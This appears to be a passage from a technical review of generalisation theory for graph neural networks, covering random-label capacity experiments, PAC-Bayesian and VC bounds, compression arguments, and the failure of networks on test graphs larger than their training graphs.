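Morris and colleagues tested how readily GNNs fit arbitrary labels. They built trees in which the root has two children and all other nodes are leaves attached to those children, so trees of equal size differ only in how the leaves are split. They gave the trees random labels and trained three-layer networks for 100,000 passes, repeating each setting 50 times. There are about 34 such trees with 70 nodes. On these, a network of width 4 could not exceed 75 per cent accuracy, while widths 64 and 256 fitted almost all the labels. Width 256 also fitted almost all the labels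 at 90 nodes, where there are about 44 trees.

These numbers are far below the VC bounds, but the experiment used only a few dozen trees, too few to find the limit of the networks' capacity. Morris and colleagues also wanted to test whether more bits per weight increase capacity, but varying the precision directly proved impractical, so they varied the width instead. They saw no clear difference between 32-bit and 64-bit weights, and 16-bit training was unstable. The experiment therefore gives no direct support for the theorem that links VC dimension to precision. The theorem's construction stores labels in the last digits of a weight, which gradient descent probably doesn't do.

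PAC-Bayesian bounds depend on the trained weights, but they also rely on worst-case assumptions. Liao and colleagues give three reasons why the bounds are large. They assume that every layer amplifies a change in the weights as much as its norm allows. They chose Gaussian noise because it makes the divergence easy to calculate, but trained weights probably follow some other distribution. Finally, their proof does not take the training algorithm into account.

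Ayday and colleagues (2026) point to two observations that bounds of this kind do not explain. Over-smoothing makes many GNNs much worse as layers are added, and some GNNs work well when neighbours tend to have the same label but badly when they don't. In both cases the network may also fail on the training nodes, so the gap can stay small while the test error is high. Even a tight bound on the gap would not reveal such a failure.

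### Bounds below 1

Some bounds for GNNs do fall below 1, as Maskey and colleagues showed in 2022 for one-layer networks on artificial graphs.

The bound √(c/m) also falls below 1 on a real dataset, MCF-7, if the network has no message-passing layers. Such a network only counts the atoms of each kind in a compound, which is enough to distinguish 11,533 compounds. With 24,993 compounds used for training, the gap is at most 0.71. Adding the training error of 8 per cent gives a guaranteed error below 79 per cent. This guarantee is formally non-vacuous but far too loose to be useful, as the observed test error is 8 per cent. With one layer, 25,417 compounds are distinguishable and the bound returns to about 1.

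In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy calculated non-vacuous PAC-Bayesian bounds for ordinary neural networks with random weights and many more parameters than training examples. Liao and colleagues suggest applying related ideas to GNNs, in particular compressing the trained network and using part of the data to choose the prior distribution over weights.

The formula for finite classes shows how much compression NCI1 would require. If a code for networks is fixed in advance and the trained network can be written in k bits, it is one of at most 2ᵏ networks. With 3,699 training molecules, the bound on the gap falls to one half, the error rate of a coin toss, when k is about 2,660, or 0.4 bits for each of the 6,593 parameters. For a bound of 16 points, the entire network would have to fit into about 270 bits. Strong compression may achieve the first target, since many trained networks keep their accuracy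 when most of their weights are removed. The second looks unachievable by this method with so few molecules.

### Whether the trends are enough

Many theorists do not expect the values of these bounds to be realistic. They consider a bound useful if it identifies the quantities that affect generalisation, even if its constants are far too large. Esser and colleagues compared only the trends of their bound with experiments, and D'Inverno and colleagues did much the same.

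The argument is reasonable, but an upper bound can grow while the gap stays the same, so the measurements have to show that the gap follows the bound. They also have to rule out the simplest alternative, that the gap grows because training accuracy is rising, and stops growing when training accuracy reaches 100 per cent.

For width and depth, the experiments favour the alternative. The gap increases while the networks are too small or shallow to fit the training graphs. Among networks that fit them, the gap hardly changes, although the bounds keep rising. The only test of graph size was the mild one with hydrogen atoms, where the gap did not grow appreciably.

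Every bound for graph classification here falls as the number of training examples, m, increases, and the measured gap usually does too. This is the one trend here that can be predicted without a theory of GNNs. In Morris and colleagues' experiments, the gap is about 40 points on ENZYMES, which has 540 training graphs, 16 to 19 points on the three datasets with roughly 4,000, and 6 points on MCF-7, which has 25,000. This comparison is only a rough indication, because the tasks differ and MCF-7's uneven classes would keep its gap small in any case.

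Analysing the trained network directly may be more promising. Ayday and colleagues describe two ways to do this. As the layers become infinitely wide, a GNN trained by gradient descent behaves like a kernel method, whose solution has an explicit formula that retains the graph's structure. For networks without activation functions, theorists have calculated the exact test error on random graphs with two communities. This error can show double descent, rising until the network can just fit the training data and then falling as more parameters are added. A VC bound that only increases with P cannot reproduce the fall. The exact calculation is less general, however, since no comparable result exists for trained nonlinear GNNs on such random graphs.

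### Test graphs larger than the training graphs

All the measurements above use training and test graphs from the same collection, as the bounds require. People often want to train a network on small graphs, which are easier to label, and use it on large ones. None of the bounds in the table covers this case. Morris and colleagues mention negative results by Yehudai and colleagues (2021), who trace the failure on larger graphs to local structures whose frequency changes as graphs grow.

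A random graph in which each pair of nodes is joined with probability 0.1 illustrates the problem. With 100 nodes, a node has about 10 neighbours and almost never more than 30. Suppose a GNN is trained on graphs of this size, and one of its units computes the number of neighbours minus 30, or zero if that is negative. The unit outputs zero on practically every training graph, so the weight on its output does not affect the training error, and gradient descent leaves that weight at its random starting value. In a graph of 1,000 nodes, a typical node has about 100 neighbours, so the unit outputs about 70. The readout sums this output over all 1,000 nodes, so the untrained weight may decide the label.

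The example depends on degrees that grow with the graph and on plain sums over neighbours. Atoms do not form more bonds in larger molecules, so this failure would not occur there. Normalised aggregation also prevents it by keeping the messages at a similar size. Ayday and colleagues summarise results showing that, for dense graphs drawn from one graphon, the output of a normalised network approaches a limit at a rate of 1/√n. A network then gives similar outputs on graphs of 100 and 10,000 nodes from the same source, but its predictions are correct on the larger graphs only if the right answer also stays the same.

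Theorists have begun to include such shifts in their bounds. Zhiyang Wang and co-workers (2025) bound the gap for graphs sampled from smooth surfaces, where the training and test surfaces may differ. Their bound decreases with the number of training nodes and increases with the dimension of the surface and the mismatch between the training and test surfaces.
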